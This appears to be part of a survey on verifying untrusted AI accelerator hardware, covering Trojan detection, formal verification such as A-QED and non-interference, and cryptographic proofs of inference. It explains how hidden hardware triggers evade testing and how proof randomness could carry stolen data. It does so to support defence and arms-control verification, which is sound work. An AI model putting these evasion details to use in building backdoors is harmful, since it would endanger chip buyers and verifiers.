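*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* includes a review of one NVDLA module, the CSB master. This module receives configuration requests from the rest of the chip, which might, for example, tell a unit where in memory to find its data. The module reads the address in each request and forwards the request to one of 17 units. An automated workflow built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, carried out the review in four steps:

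1. It listed what needs protection, including the signals by which the module accepts a request, the contents of the request and the logic that picks the destination. It matched each item to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of common flaws.
2. It described a threat. Each request has 50 bits: 16 for the address, 32 for the data and two for control. None of them identifies the sender or its privileges. The module also accepts requests at all times, so an untrusted part of the chip that can reach it could change the settings of any unit.
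3. It planned five tests with 31 requests in total. These were a write to one of NVDLA's memory interfaces, writes to three other units that can access memory, a read, a scan of 18 addresses (one for each unit and one unused), and eight writes in quick succession.
4. It ran the tests in simulation. The module forwarded 30 of the 31 requests to a unit without checking whether the sender had permission. It also accepted the request to the unused address, but passed it to a dummy destination.

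The survey treats formal verification as a core part of security reviews, but it reports no formal checks of this module. The simulation covered 31 of about 10^15 possible requests. This low coverage hardly matters for a missing permission check, because an engineer can confirm that by reading the source. But 31 ordinary requests would almost certainly not trigger a hidden function that waits for one particular request.

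NVDLA's designers may have left out the check deliberately, expecting another part of the chip to filter requests. According to the survey, the danger depends on how a chip's designer connects the module. The survey suggests three remedies: filtering requests before they reach the module, adding the sender's identity to each request, or having the module accept a request only after a permission check.

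The review gives very little assurance to a buyer who fears a backdoor. The CSB master only passes settings to 17 other units, which do the arithmetic and move the data. The review tested whether requests reached those units, but not what the units did with them. It also started from a catalogue of known weaknesses, and someone planting a backdoor has no reason to choose one of those.

### No clean copy to compare with

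Searching would be much easier with a golden reference, a trusted version of the design that the inspector could check for differences. *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* (Gaikwad, Cruz et al., 2021) explains why a buyer usually has none. The paper studies blocks that one company designs and another builds into its chips. Apple's A9 phone chip, for example, contained a graphics core from Imagination Technologies. The buyer gets the design and a general description of it from the same vendor, and no independent version exists.

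Inspectors sometimes look for Trojans by measuring a chip's power use or delays. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, when the design comes from the suspect vendor, that design determines which measurements count as normal. They also say the vendor can hide a larger circuit with a more complicated trigger, because there is no original to compare the design with.

Publishing an accelerator's design source, as Nvidia did with NVDLA, lets more people search it for hidden functions but doesn't give them a trusted copy to compare it with, so they have to identify them from the circuit's structure or from what it can do.

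### Looking for suspicious circuits

A backdoor must stay inactive during testing, so the logic that detects its trigger rarely changes state. In *Design for Assurance*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) look for such logic by converting the netlist into small look-up tables, each of which lists an output for every combination of a few inputs. They then simulate the circuit and flag tables whose output almost never changes, or whose inputs never take certain combinations. A formal tool tries to prove that each suspect signal can never change. If the proof fails, the tool returns an input that changes the signal, which may be the trigger.

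One example from Hu and colleagues is an encryption circuit that leaks its key after one particular 128-bit input. It comes from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with planted Trojans. One of the tables that recognise this input never changed its output in 20,000 random tests. The version with the Trojan also had 17 tables with extremely lopsided contents, which an inspector could spot without running any tests. Hu and colleagues report that their method detects Trojans from Trust-Hub and some more recent ones. They also warn that methods that look for signals that rarely change can raise many false alarms. Circuits that handle rare errors also have such signals.

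FANCI, an earlier method that Gaikwad and colleagues discuss, measures an input's influence on a wire by counting how often flipping the input would change the wire, over all combinations of the other inputs. In the leaking multiply-accumulate unit, one wire signals that the 64-bit trigger has arrived. Flipping one of the 64 bits changes this wire only if the other 63 bits are already right, which is true for one combination in 2^63, or about one in 9 × 10^18. By contrast, flipping the last bit of one number in an addition always changes the last bit of the sum. An inspector would flag wires with very weak influences, so the leaking unit's trigger wire would stand out. However, the calculation takes so long for logic with many inputs that Gaikwad and colleagues consider FANCI difficult to use on large designs.

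Gaikwad and colleagues instead use the suspect design itself to train a classifier to recognise the wires of a Trojan. Earlier classifiers often learned from trusted designs, which might look nothing like the suspect one. Gaikwad and colleagues label all the suspect design's wires harmless, then use software to insert many known kinds of Trojan, whose wires they label malicious. If the vendor has planted a Trojan, its wires will be mislabelled, but the correct labels should outweigh these few errors. The classifier then assesses each wire by features such as how often its value changes and how hard it is to control from outside. Further programs discard isolated flagged wires, because the wires of a Trojan usually connect to one another.

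The method was tested on ten Trust-Hub designs, eight of which are versions of a simple serial-port controller, and compared with two earlier methods.

| Method | Designs tested | Harmless wires flagged | Trojan wires missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaikwad and colleagues | 10 | 25 | 7 |
| Earlier classifier, trained on other designs | 7 | 42 | 11 |
| SC-COTD, as first published | 9 | 21 | 0 |
| SC-COTD, as rebuilt by Gaikwad and colleagues | 10 | 60 | 52 |

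On any one design, their classifier flagged at most six harmless wires and missed at most four malicious ones. An inspector can find a Trojan from only some of its wires, so these are good results. But the last two rows suggest that success depends heavily on details of the software. SC-COTD, which groups wires by how hard they are to control and observe, missed no malicious wires in its published results, but the rebuilt version missed 52. All ten designs also contained a Trojan, so the test doesn't show how often the classifier would raise an alarm over a clean design. A serial-port controller is also tiny compared with an accelerator, so the results may not carry over.

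Researchers have also designed Trojans to evade heuristics like these, and some have succeeded. A search for suspicious circuits can lead an inspector to a backdoor, but finding nothing is weak evidence that a design is clean.

Information-flow tracking depends less on how a circuit looks. The inspector labels the secret data, and software works out which wires the label can reach. Consider an AND gate with one secret input and one public input. If the public input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the secret is, so the label stops there. If the public input is 1, the output equals the secret and gets the label. If the label reaches the debug port while debugging is off, the design has a leak, even if every gate along the way looks ordinary.

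Some tools track labels while they simulate the circuit. Adam Sherer of Cadence, which sells design software, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Vulnerabilities Difficult To Detect In Verification Flow* that simulators and emulators let such tools handle larger designs. But a simulation follows labels only for the inputs it runs, so it would miss the leak unless those inputs included the trigger. The inspector needs a proof to cover every input.

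### Proving a property

Formal verification starts with a model and a property. The model describes the values that a circuit's registers can hold and how each input changes them from one clock cycle to the next. Software can derive this model from the HDL source. The property is a statement that should always be true of the model, such as "while debugging is off, the debug port outputs zero".

As in equivalence checking, a solver then looks for a counterexample, which in this case is a sequence of inputs that makes the property false. For the leaking unit, that sequence would contain the trigger. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the property holds for every input. The solver may also run out of time or memory, in which case the engineer learns very little.

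Many tools use bounded model checking, which covers every sequence of inputs up to a certain length. If a tool has checked all sequences of up to 30 clock cycles, the design could still contain a backdoor that takes 31 cycles to trigger. Engineers often remove this limit with induction, proving that a property holds when the chip starts and that if it holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next. The second proof can fail even if the design always satisfies the property, because the solver may start from a state the chip can never reach. The engineer then has to find additional facts that rule out such states.

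David Landoll, who manages formal verification products at Siemens EDA, told Semiconductor Engineering that formal verification is the only method that can establish that something never happens. Simulation only shows that the inputs someone tried didn't expose a problem. Landoll has an interest in selling these tools, but his reasoning is correct. He also acknowledges that the tools can't analyse a design approaching a billion gates as a whole. For such designs, he recommends additional software that checks whether parts of the chip are isolated from one another. For example, it can find an unexpected connection to the root of trust, the part of the chip that holds its secret key.

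Landoll also warns that if the person running the tool is the adversary, "then all hope is lost". Two people could check each other's work, but he thinks the doubled cost would deter most companies. The cost would matter less to states negotiating over hardware worth billions. A Verifier that distrusts the designer should run the tools itself.

### Accelerators that agree with themselves

A property only covers what its author thought of, and writing a full set for a new accelerator takes a lot of work. Singh, Lonsing and colleagues (2020), in *A-QED Verification of Hardware Accelerators*, found a way to avoid much of this. Their method, A-QED, checks a property that a large class of accelerators should have: the same input always gives the same output. Write inᵢ for the i-th input in a sequence and outᵢ for the corresponding output. The accelerator is consistent if, for every possible sequence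 and all positions i and k,

inᵢ = inₖ → outᵢ = outₖ

The solver looks for a sequence of inputs in which the same input appears twice but gives two different outputs. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, an accelerator has four queues that should all freeze when the chip pauses, but the designer forgot to connect the pause signal to the fourth. If the pause comes at the wrong moment, this queue loses an input and the accelerator returns the result for a different one. Because the same input gives the right result at other times, A-QED can catch the bug by comparing the two outputs, without being given the right one.

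A-QED also checks that the accelerator always responds within a set number of cycles. The original version works only if earlier inputs don't affect later results. *G-QED* (Chattopadhyay, Devarajegowda and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction by comparing runs in which the relevant stored values are the same, so it also covers accelerators with adjustable settings or stored values.

| Method | Design | Gates | Effort | Effort with usual methods |
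|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-QED (2020) | A memory controller | 97,600 | 1 person-day | 30 person-days |
| A-QED, split into parts (2021) | NVDLA | 16 million | 1 person-month | 9 person-months |
| G-QED (2023) | Two industrial AI engines | 71,000 each | 21 person-days | 370 person-days |

In all three tests, the new method found every bug that the usual methods had found in the designs it covered. It also found new bugs in the memory controller. One of them had crashed an application after 70 clock cycles, and A-QED reproduced it in six cycles after a one-second search. G-QED found nine new bugs in the AI engines, which had already passed their final checks before manufacture. Four of these came from inaccuracies in the specification and five from the source code. The nine-month figure for NVDLA is a rough estimate based on the dates of changes in its public code repository.

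The size of a design is a serious obstacle. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran the original A-QED on the whole of NVDLA in 2021, it hadn't finished after 12 hours. They then split the design into 89 parts. The consistency check was suitable for 46 of them and found 11 bugs, taking a little over a minute per bug on average.

But they first translated NVDLA by hand from its HDL source into C, an ordinary programming language. The translation removed the parallel operation and pipelining (overlapping successive steps) that make an accelerator fast. A Verifier would need to show that the C program matches the HDL source, and a backdoor in the circuits that coordinate parallel work might not appear in the C program. The same work includes a design with over 200 million gates, but none of its parts suited the consistency check, and a different tool found its only bug.

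G-QED works directly on the HDL source. Its largest test was on NVDLA's convolution buffer, which has about 300,000 gates. *Quick & Thorough Verification of Processors and Hardware Accelerators*, by Chattopadhyay, Trippel and colleagues, describes G-QED as thorough for designs of half a million gates and leaves designs with millions of gates to future work.

Even with unlimited computing power, a consistency check would miss malicious behaviour that is itself consistent. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that A-QED misses an error if the input gives the same wrong output every time. It would also miss the leak in the multiply-accumulate unit, even if the solver treated the debug port as an output. Whenever the unit receives the trigger while holding the same running total, it returns the same new total and leaks the same data.

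An inspector using G-QED might still catch a leak, depending on which value the unit exposes. Engineers have to list the stored values that can affect a result. If the unit leaked a value that wasn't on the list, the solver would find two runs that should match but show different data at the debug port. But the running total belongs on the list because it affects the next total, so the solver would miss a leak of that value. In the industrial test, the design engineers helped draw up the list, and a dishonest designer could add any value the backdoor needs.

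Singh and colleagues add a third check to catch the ordinary bugs that the first two miss. It compares the result of each operation with a specification. They prove that the three checks together guarantee correct outputs for accelerators that can always return to their initial state. However, the guarantee covers only what the specification describes. If the specification describes the totals but omits the debug port, the leaking unit passes all three checks.

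### Keeping secrets out of public outputs

To catch the leak, a Verifier can compare runs in which the secrets differ. Divide the inputs into public inputs p and secret inputs s, and write O(p, s) for everything that appears at the public outputs over time. A design satisfies non-interference if

O(p, s) = O(p, s′) for all p, s and s′

If this holds, someone who watches the public outputs learns nothing about the secrets, because any other secrets would have produced the same outputs. (Singh and colleagues call an accelerator "non-interfering" if one input doesn't affect the result of another. That is a different property.)

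The solver can check whether secrets affect the public outputs by using two identical copies of the circuit, much as in equivalence checking. Both copies receive the same public inputs, but the solver can choose different secrets for each. It looks for any difference between their public outputs.

In the leaking unit, the numbers to multiply and the running total are secret. The output that carries the totals is also treated as secret, since it goes only to the owner. The debug port and the debugging switch are public, and the switch is off. If the first copy receives the trigger among its numbers and the second doesn't, the first sends its data to the debug port while the second sends nothing. The public outputs then differ, so the design fails the check. The solver returns the two runs as a counterexample, and one of them contains the trigger.

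Random testing had almost no chance of finding this trigger, but the solver covers all inputs. The rule does not refer to the trigger or the circuit that recognises it, so the Verifier only has to decide which data is secret and which outputs are public.

The rule is harder to state for a whole accelerator, because some public outputs have to depend on secrets. Encrypted data leaving the chip depends on the key and the original data, and the time a job takes depends on the size of the model. The Verifier has to write an exception for each of these, and a leak could pass through an exception that is too broad.

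Non-interference also covers only secrecy. A circuit that shuts the chip down after a public signal can satisfy it, because the shutdown reveals no secrets. Hu and colleagues note that information-flow checks can miss Trojans that make a chip stop working. A-QED's response check is more useful here, because an input that stops the accelerator from responding would violate it. The solver could find that input if the shutdown happens within the cycles it explores.

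### What a proof about source code leaves out

HDL source describes timing in whole clock cycles. A proof about the source can therefore cover a result that arrives one cycle late, but it can't cover smaller delays within a cycle or the chip's power draw and radio emissions. A multiplier might satisfy non-interference at every port and still draw slightly more power for some numbers than for others. Landoll told Semiconductor Engineering that radio emissions are the biggest exposure, because AI can now find patterns in them that a person with an oscilloscope once had to spot.

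The model also assumes that registers change only as the source describes. In the same article, Mike Borza of the design software company Synopsys points out that an attacker may disturb a whole region of a chip at once, whereas engineers planning for accidents mostly consider one or a few flipped bits. Such a disturbance could put the chip into a state that the proof had ruled out.

Confidentiality can be lost even without physical effects. Each form of a chip fills in details that the previous form left open. Engineers call the new form a refinement if it only does what the previous one allows. Refinement preserves rules about single runs, so if the source never allows output at the debug port while debugging is off, a netlist that refines it can't produce any either. But refinement doesn't always preserve non-interference, which compares several runs.

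For example, suppose the source allows an idle output pin to be either 0 or 1. Designers often leave such choices open so that synthesis software can pick the value that takes fewer gates. The set of allowed outputs, O(p, s), is then {0, 1} for every secret, so the pin reveals nothing. Now suppose the netlist sets the pin to the first bit of the secret key. This bit is always 0 or 1, so the netlist is a valid refinement of the source, even though it leaks part of the key.

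A designer can prevent this by fixing every output for every cycle in the source. If an equivalence check then shows that the netlist gives exactly the same outputs, the netlist also has non-interference. A Verifier could reasonably demand this for a small security module. For a whole accelerator, it would probably make the chip somewhat larger and slower, and the designer would have to do it before manufacture.

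### How far AI assistance has come

Most of the work in formal verification goes into writing properties and splitting up proofs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that, with the usual methods, preparation alone took 250 person-days for the two AI engines in the 2023 test. Language models could take over some of this work, and researchers began trying this several years ago. *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (Wang, Alrahis and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoSVA2, a system in which GPT-4 wrote properties from source code, without a specification, and a formal tool checked them. The system found a previously unknown bug in a chip design built around Ariane, an open-source processor.

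By 2026, researchers had built AI tools for almost every step of a security review. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* lists systems that identify what needs protection, write properties, track information flows, and locate and repair bugs. It describes test planning as one of the most practical near-term uses, because people can easily review a plan. It also warns that a property written by AI is useful only if it runs correctly and restricts the design. For example, a solver would easily prove a rule about a situation that can never arise, but the proof wouldn't show whether the design contains a backdoor.

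This division of labour suits a Verifier who trusts nobody, because people can read each property the AI proposes and a solver can check it. The danger is that the AI omits a property. A solver can't detect that a rule about the debug port is missing, so the Verifier still needs its own account of what the chip must not do.

Tutorial slides from Stanford University's High Assurance Computer Architectures Lab, which cite work from 2026, describe generating properties from templates when many designs need the same guarantee. One of the lab's tools, SynthLC, checks HDL source against rules about side-channel leakage. The lab proposes AI assistance for properties specific to one design, and it lists using AI to break large proofs into small ones as ongoing work. The slides also cite a 2024 Siemens finding that critical bugs reach the first manufactured chips in more than 85% of projects, even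 though verification takes over half the effort.

AI can also help attackers. Landoll told Semiconductor Engineering that AI could reduce three years of an attacker's work to three hours. He still thinks formal verification can protect against such an attacker, whom he compares to a very clever hacker with unlimited time. A completed proof covers every input in the model, so searching faster for a bad input doesn't help the attacker. But this protection covers only the properties that someone has proved, and an attacker can use AI to look for gaps between them.

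The published AI results provide little evidence about whole accelerators. AutoSVA2 made its discovery in a processor-based design, and the NVDLA review covered a single module, without a gate count or a proof. The largest accelerator in which a consistency check found bugs in these tests is ISmartDNN, a neural-network design with 42 million gates. Chattopadhyay and colleagues split it up in 2021 using annotations they inserted by hand. AI has improved a great deal since GPT-4, so the early results are a poor guide to what current systems could do with a design of that size. A Verifier could let them search for as long as it liked, but it would still need a completed proof to rule out a hidden function.

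## Checking the results of chips that are not trusted

When it isn't possible to search a whole accelerator design for hidden functions, checking the chip's answers may be enough. If a fast, untrusted chip must supply a proof with every answer, a slower trusted chip can check the proofs and reject wrong answers, regardless of who designed or built the fast chip.

*Verifiable ASICs* (Walfish, 2016) describes this arrangement, which Walfish developed with Riad Wahby and other colleagues. An ASIC is a chip made for one particular task. A government that distrusts foreign foundries could have its ASICs made at home, but Walfish counted only five countries with cutting-edge foundries. Older foundries are a poor substitute. By Walfish's rule of thumb, a circuit's area grows with the square of its transistors' dimensions and its energy use with the cube, so doing the same work at 350 nm, the technology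 of 1997, instead of 7 nm would take about 2,500 times the area and 125,000 times the energy.

### A slow chip that checks a fast one

In Walfish's arrangement, the buyer designs two chips. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes the fast chip, an older trusted foundry makes the checking chip, and a trusted company puts them together. The fast chip receives an input x and returns a result y, which should equal F(x), the correct output of the agreed computation F. The checking chip then queries the fast chip about how it computed y, and accepts or rejects the result. This is worth doing if the two chips together cost less than a trusted chip that computes F by itself.

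Walfish assumes that the foundry is the untrusted party, but the proof doesn't depend on any assumption about the fast chip, so it would work just as well if a rival had designed that chip. The buyer still has to trust the design and manufacture of the checking chip, but this is a much smaller problem because the checking chip can use old technology. In the German scanning experiment, inspectors found every altered cell on the chips at 40 nm and above, and structures at 350 nm are far larger.

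### How the questioning works

The two chips first need F written as an arithmetic circuit, made of layers of additions and multiplications on whole numbers modulo a large prime. Each layer takes its inputs only from the layer before. The checking chip starts from the claimed outputs and works backwards. At each layer, the sum-check protocol turns a claim about that layer's results into a claim about the previous layer's results. The last claim is about the original inputs, which the checking chip has, so it can check that claim itself.

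To see how the sum-check protocol works, suppose the fast chip claims that the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. The formula P(a, b) = 3 − a + 2b + 3ab produces these four numbers when a and b are each 0 or 1.

1. The fast chip adds up the terms over b and sends the result, F₁(a) = P(a, 0) + P(a, 1) = 8 + a. The checking chip confirms that F₁(0) + F₁(1) = 8 + 9 = 17. It then picks a random number, say a = 4, and works out F₁(4) = 12.
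2. The fast chip sends F₂(b) = P(4, b) = −1 + 14b. The checking chip confirms that F₂(0) + F₂(1) = −1 + 13 = 12. It picks another random number, say b = 3, and works out F₂(3) = 41.
3. The checking chip confirms that P(4, 3) = 41.

Suppose the fast chip had claimed a total of 18. It would have had to send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 18, such as 8 + 2a. This line differs from the true one, and two different straight lines meet in at most one point. Unless the checking chip happens to pick that point, the fast chip is left with another false claim in the next round, and the last check detects the error.

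Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. In the full protocol, the value in the last step depends on results from the previous layer, and the chips use the next sum-check to establish it.

Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017), in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, give an upper limit on the chance that a wrong result passes. For N copies of a circuit that is d layers deep and G gates wide, with |y| outputs and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the chance is below

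(⌈log₂ |y|⌉ + 6d log₂(GN)) / p

This limit is about one in 10¹⁵ for 1,024 copies of a circuit 20 layers deep and 256 gates wide, using the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. It holds however much computing power the fast chip has.

The checking chip also does much less work than the computation requires. Computing all the copies directly takes about 5.2 million additions and multiplications. Leaving aside constant factors and preparation, checking them takes a few hundred steps for the layers and about 520,000 to process the inputs and outputs.

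### What Zebra and Giraffe saved

Walfish and his colleagues built a prototype called Zebra, which consists of hardware designs for the two chips and software that simulates them. Zebra relies heavily on pipelining. While one part of the fast chip handles queries about the output layer of one computation, other parts handle queries about deeper layers of earlier ones. This let Zebra produce 10,000 to 100,000 proofs a second, while existing software took at least 10 seconds per proof.

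Walfish didn't consider speed a serious test, because a trusted chip could compute F itself. He therefore compared Zebra's energy use with that of a trusted chip computing F alone. The comparison assumed a trusted foundry at 350 nm, an untrusted one at 7 nm, chips of at most 200 mm² and at most 150 watts of total power. It included the energy used for communication between the chips. Nobody manufactured the chips, so the figures come from simulations, published chip designs and standard rules for how energy use changes with transistor size.

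Walfish reports testing Zebra on two computations. The first was the number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses whole numbers modulo a prime, with 64 to 8,192 values. The second was the main operation of Curve25519, a widely used encryption method, with 84 to 1,147 copies running in parallel. Zebra saved energy only when the computation was large enough, and Walfish calls the improvement modest. Zebra also needs a wide technology gap between the two foundries and a computation that suits a shallow arithmetic circuit.

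These comparisons left out the work of preparing some values that the checking chip needs. The values depend on the chip's random questions but not on the input, and preparing them takes about as much work as running the computation. Zebra's designers assumed that someone would prepare these values elsewhere and share them among many pairs of chips. The paper on Zebra's successor, Giraffe, called this a "preposterous assumption about daily delivery of hard drives". Wahby and Walfish worked on both designs.

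The comparison for Giraffe includes the energy used for preparation. Giraffe runs many copies of the same computation on different inputs, so the checking chip can prepare once and reuse that work. Wahby and colleagues found that with about 30 copies or more, Giraffe used less energy than the trusted chip alone. The break-even point was about 40 copies for circuits 8 gates wide and about 20 for circuits more than 1,024 gates wide. Giraffe also handled computations 500 times larger than Zebra could.

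However, these savings are only in energy. Giraffe's fast chip can need so much area that, for the same speed, the pair costs more to manufacture than a trusted chip that does the whole computation. The savings also shrink as the trusted foundry catches up with the untrusted one. Giraffe is therefore most useful to a country whose own foundries are decades behind and that runs the same computation many times.

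Neural networks run the same operations on many inputs, but only some of those operations suit an arithmetic circuit. Matrix multiplication does, because it consists entirely of additions and multiplications. Picking the larger of two numbers takes a processor one step, but it takes many operations modulo a prime.

### Checking a matrix multiplication with a random vector

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in a neural network, and a trusted chip can check it without asking any questions. Suppose an accelerator receives two n by n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that it claims is their product. The checker picks a random vector r and tests whether

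A(Br) = Cr

If C = AB, the two sides are always equal. If C is wrong, write D = C − AB for the error. The test passes only if Dr = 0. Suppose the entry of D in row i and column j isn't zero. Row i of Dr is then

Dᵢ₁r₁ + … + Dᵢⱼrⱼ + … + Dᵢₙrₙ

Whatever the other random numbers are, at most one value of rⱼ makes this sum zero. If the checker works modulo a prime near 2³¹ and picks each entry of r at random from all possible values, the probability that a wrong C passes is at most about one in 2 billion. A second random vector reduces this bound to about one in 5 × 10¹⁸.

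The usual way of computing AB takes n³ multiplications. The checker computes only three matrix-vector products, Br, A(Br) and Cr, which take n² multiplications each. For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion, so a checker that is 1,000 times slower than the accelerator could keep up with the arithmetic.

Moving the data to the checker is harder. If A and B hold 8-bit numbers and C holds 32-bit numbers, the checker has to read about 100 megabytes. An H100 accelerator, rated at roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, could finish the multiplication in about 70 microseconds. Checking every result at that rate would require reading about 1.5 terabytes a second. Zebra had the same problem on a smaller scale, and its designers proposed stacking the two chips in one package. A checker for an accelerator could instead test a random sample of the multiplications.

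The saving also depends on the shape of the matrices. If A has only m rows, the multiplication takes mn² steps and the check takes n² + 2mn. A chatbot writing a single reply produces one word fragment at a time, so it multiplies a single row by each weight matrix. In that case m = 1, and the check takes slightly more work than the multiplication. The checker can avoid this by computing Br once for each weight matrix B and reusing it, which leaves 2mn steps per check, but it then has to keep r secret for as long as it reuses Br.

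An accelerator that has access to r can pass the check with an error D for which Dr = 0. The checker must therefore pick r after the accelerator has committed to C, or never reveal it. If the checker reuses r, giving the accelerator access to which answers were rejected might also leak information about r.

### Why rounding gets in the way

The random-vector check assumes exact arithmetic, but AI accelerators mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. With three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An accelerator splits long sums among thousands of circuits, and the order of the additions can change the result.

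*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that results change with the program that carries out the multiplication, the number of requests processed together and the order of the additions. Such a change can affect which of two almost equally likely words a language model picks, and every later word may then differ, so two honest runs can produce different texts.

For the same reason, A(Br) and Cr will rarely match exactly in floating-point arithmetic, even if the accelerator has not altered the result. If the checker accepts small differences, it could miss a deliberate change to one entry of C. Each entry of Cr combines a whole row of C, which might hold 4,096 entries, and their combined rounding errors could be as large as the change.

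Whole numbers avoid this problem. The product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, so the sum of 4,096 such products is at most about 67 million. That fits easily into 32 bits, so the accelerator doesn't need to round, and the order of the additions makes no difference. The checker only has to confirm that every number stays well below the prime. Otherwise, the accelerator could add the prime to an entry of C and the check would still pass.

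Solberg, of the company MoonMath.ai, uses whole numbers for an entire language model, including the steps between the multiplications. This makes the model less accurate. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the whole-number version and the usual 16-bit version had the same most likely next word fragment at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics stayed within two percentage points of the 16-bit versions' scores. A provider would have to run the whole-number version for its customers, because the proof doesn't apply to the 16-bit version.

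### Proofs for whole neural networks

A user who checks a whole network with random vectors has to hold its weights and redo every step that isn't a matrix multiplication. A cryptographic proof can cover all the steps at once, and the user needs only a commitment to the weights, which is a short fingerprint that the provider can't later match to different weights. Many of these proofs use the sum-check protocol, as Zebra did, because each entry of a matrix product is a sum. They usually replace the checker's random questions with numbers computed from the proof so far, which lets anyone check the proof later without talking to the prover.

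*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects reported costs for many such systems. The table combines some of these figures with Solberg's. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Work proved | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | 124 million | One run of GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds | Server processor |
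| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | One step of fine-tuning | 122 to 249 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| Sable | 32 billion | One sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 passes over 1,024 tokens each | 223 seconds | One H100 GPU |

Xia and colleagues warn that such figures aren't directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware, security and the claims they prove. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the single token, or word fragment, that follows the text. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including any random choices and where the model stopped.

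Producing Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same whole-number model, or about 90 times as long as running the model with faster 8-bit software. At public GPU rental prices, proving 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 megabytes, and one core of an ordinary processor can check it in 19 seconds. Solberg measured his own system, but he has published the code, so others can repeat the tests.

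Proofs still take a lot of computation, partly because accelerators are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits, according to Xia and colleagues. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the intermediate data totals about 2.9 terabytes, so the prover has to work through it layer by layer.

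Proofs of training are further behind. Xia and colleagues estimate that VeriLoRA's proof of a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as much work as the step itself, and fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports on a less demanding approach for models of up to 13 billion parameters. According to Xia and colleagues, the trainer proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. This doesn't prove how the trainer reached that score. The reported proving times are also sums of measurements of separate operations. No method yet comes close to giving a Verifier proof of a complete frontier training run.

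Proving only a sample of answers can make proofs practical for everyday use. If proving an answer takes 50 times as much computing as producing it, proving one answer in 1,000 would add only 5% to the original computing. The provider would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones it must prove. A rare wrong answer would probably still go undetected. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a related method that proves a sample of a model's layers. Its largest test, on a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, was a single run.

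Other methods give up some certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.4 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to check it. But the faster method's guarantee depends on what the paper calls separability assumptions instead of cryptographic ones.

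A Verifier with fast accelerators that it trusts would do better to rerun the model, which takes about as much computation as the original run. Proofs make sense when the Verifier's only trusted hardware is slow, as in Walfish's arrangement, or when the Verifier isn't allowed to see the weights. In the second case, it needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the claim is true and reveals nothing else. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge. Sable's are not, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights.

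### What a correct answer establishes

If every answer from an untrusted accelerator comes with a valid proof, the user knows that each answer is what the agreed program produces from the given input and the committed weights. This guarantee has a tiny chance of error and depends on the assumptions behind the cryptography. It holds whatever the accelerator's design contains, because if a backdoor changed an answer, the accelerator could not produce a valid proof of it.

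Nobody has to inspect the accelerator's design to check its results with proofs. The user must still trust the device and software that check the proofs. The user must also trust the program itself, because a proof that a harmful program ran correctly doesn't make the program safe.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties that a trusted computer can have. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the computation, confidentiality means that secrets stay hidden, and availability means that the computer keeps working for its users. A proof of the result establishes only integrity.

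The leaking multiply-accumulate unit, for example, would still pass. Ruling out its leak takes a rule about the design, such as non-interference.

Closing every port except the one for results might not be enough either. A zero-knowledge proof contains random numbers that hide the secrets. If the accelerator chooses these numbers, it can encode stolen data in them, and the proof will still pass. Someone outside who knows the encoding could then read the data from the published proof. The accelerator can do the same whenever several different outputs count as correct. Solberg's rules leave less room for this because they fix every rounding step and derive the random word choices from a number that the server didn't choose.

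Checking results also doesn't protect availability. If a vendor has built a remote shutdown into the accelerator and someone triggers it, the user will notice that no proof has arrived but won't get an answer.

Undeclared computation matters most for an agreement between states. A government could supply valid proofs for all the work it declares and use its spare capacity to train a forbidden model. The proofs show that the declared work took place, so they establish a minimum for how much the chips have computed. To enforce a limit on training, a Verifier needs a maximum, so it must separately determine how much the chips could have computed in the same time.

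### Sharing a secret among suppliers

Redundancy can protect some secrets that a proof of correctness does not. The simplest form runs the same job on chips from several suppliers, which reveals wrong answers but gives every chip the secret. Myst, a system presented in *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017), splits the secret so that no chip holds all of it.

Myst creates and uses cryptographic keys, for tasks such as decrypting messages and signing documents. A group of k chips creates a key together:

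1. Each chip picks a random secret number xᵢ and computes Yᵢ = xᵢ·G. Here G is a public point on an elliptic curve, a structure in which multiplying by a number is easy but working out the number from the result is infeasible.
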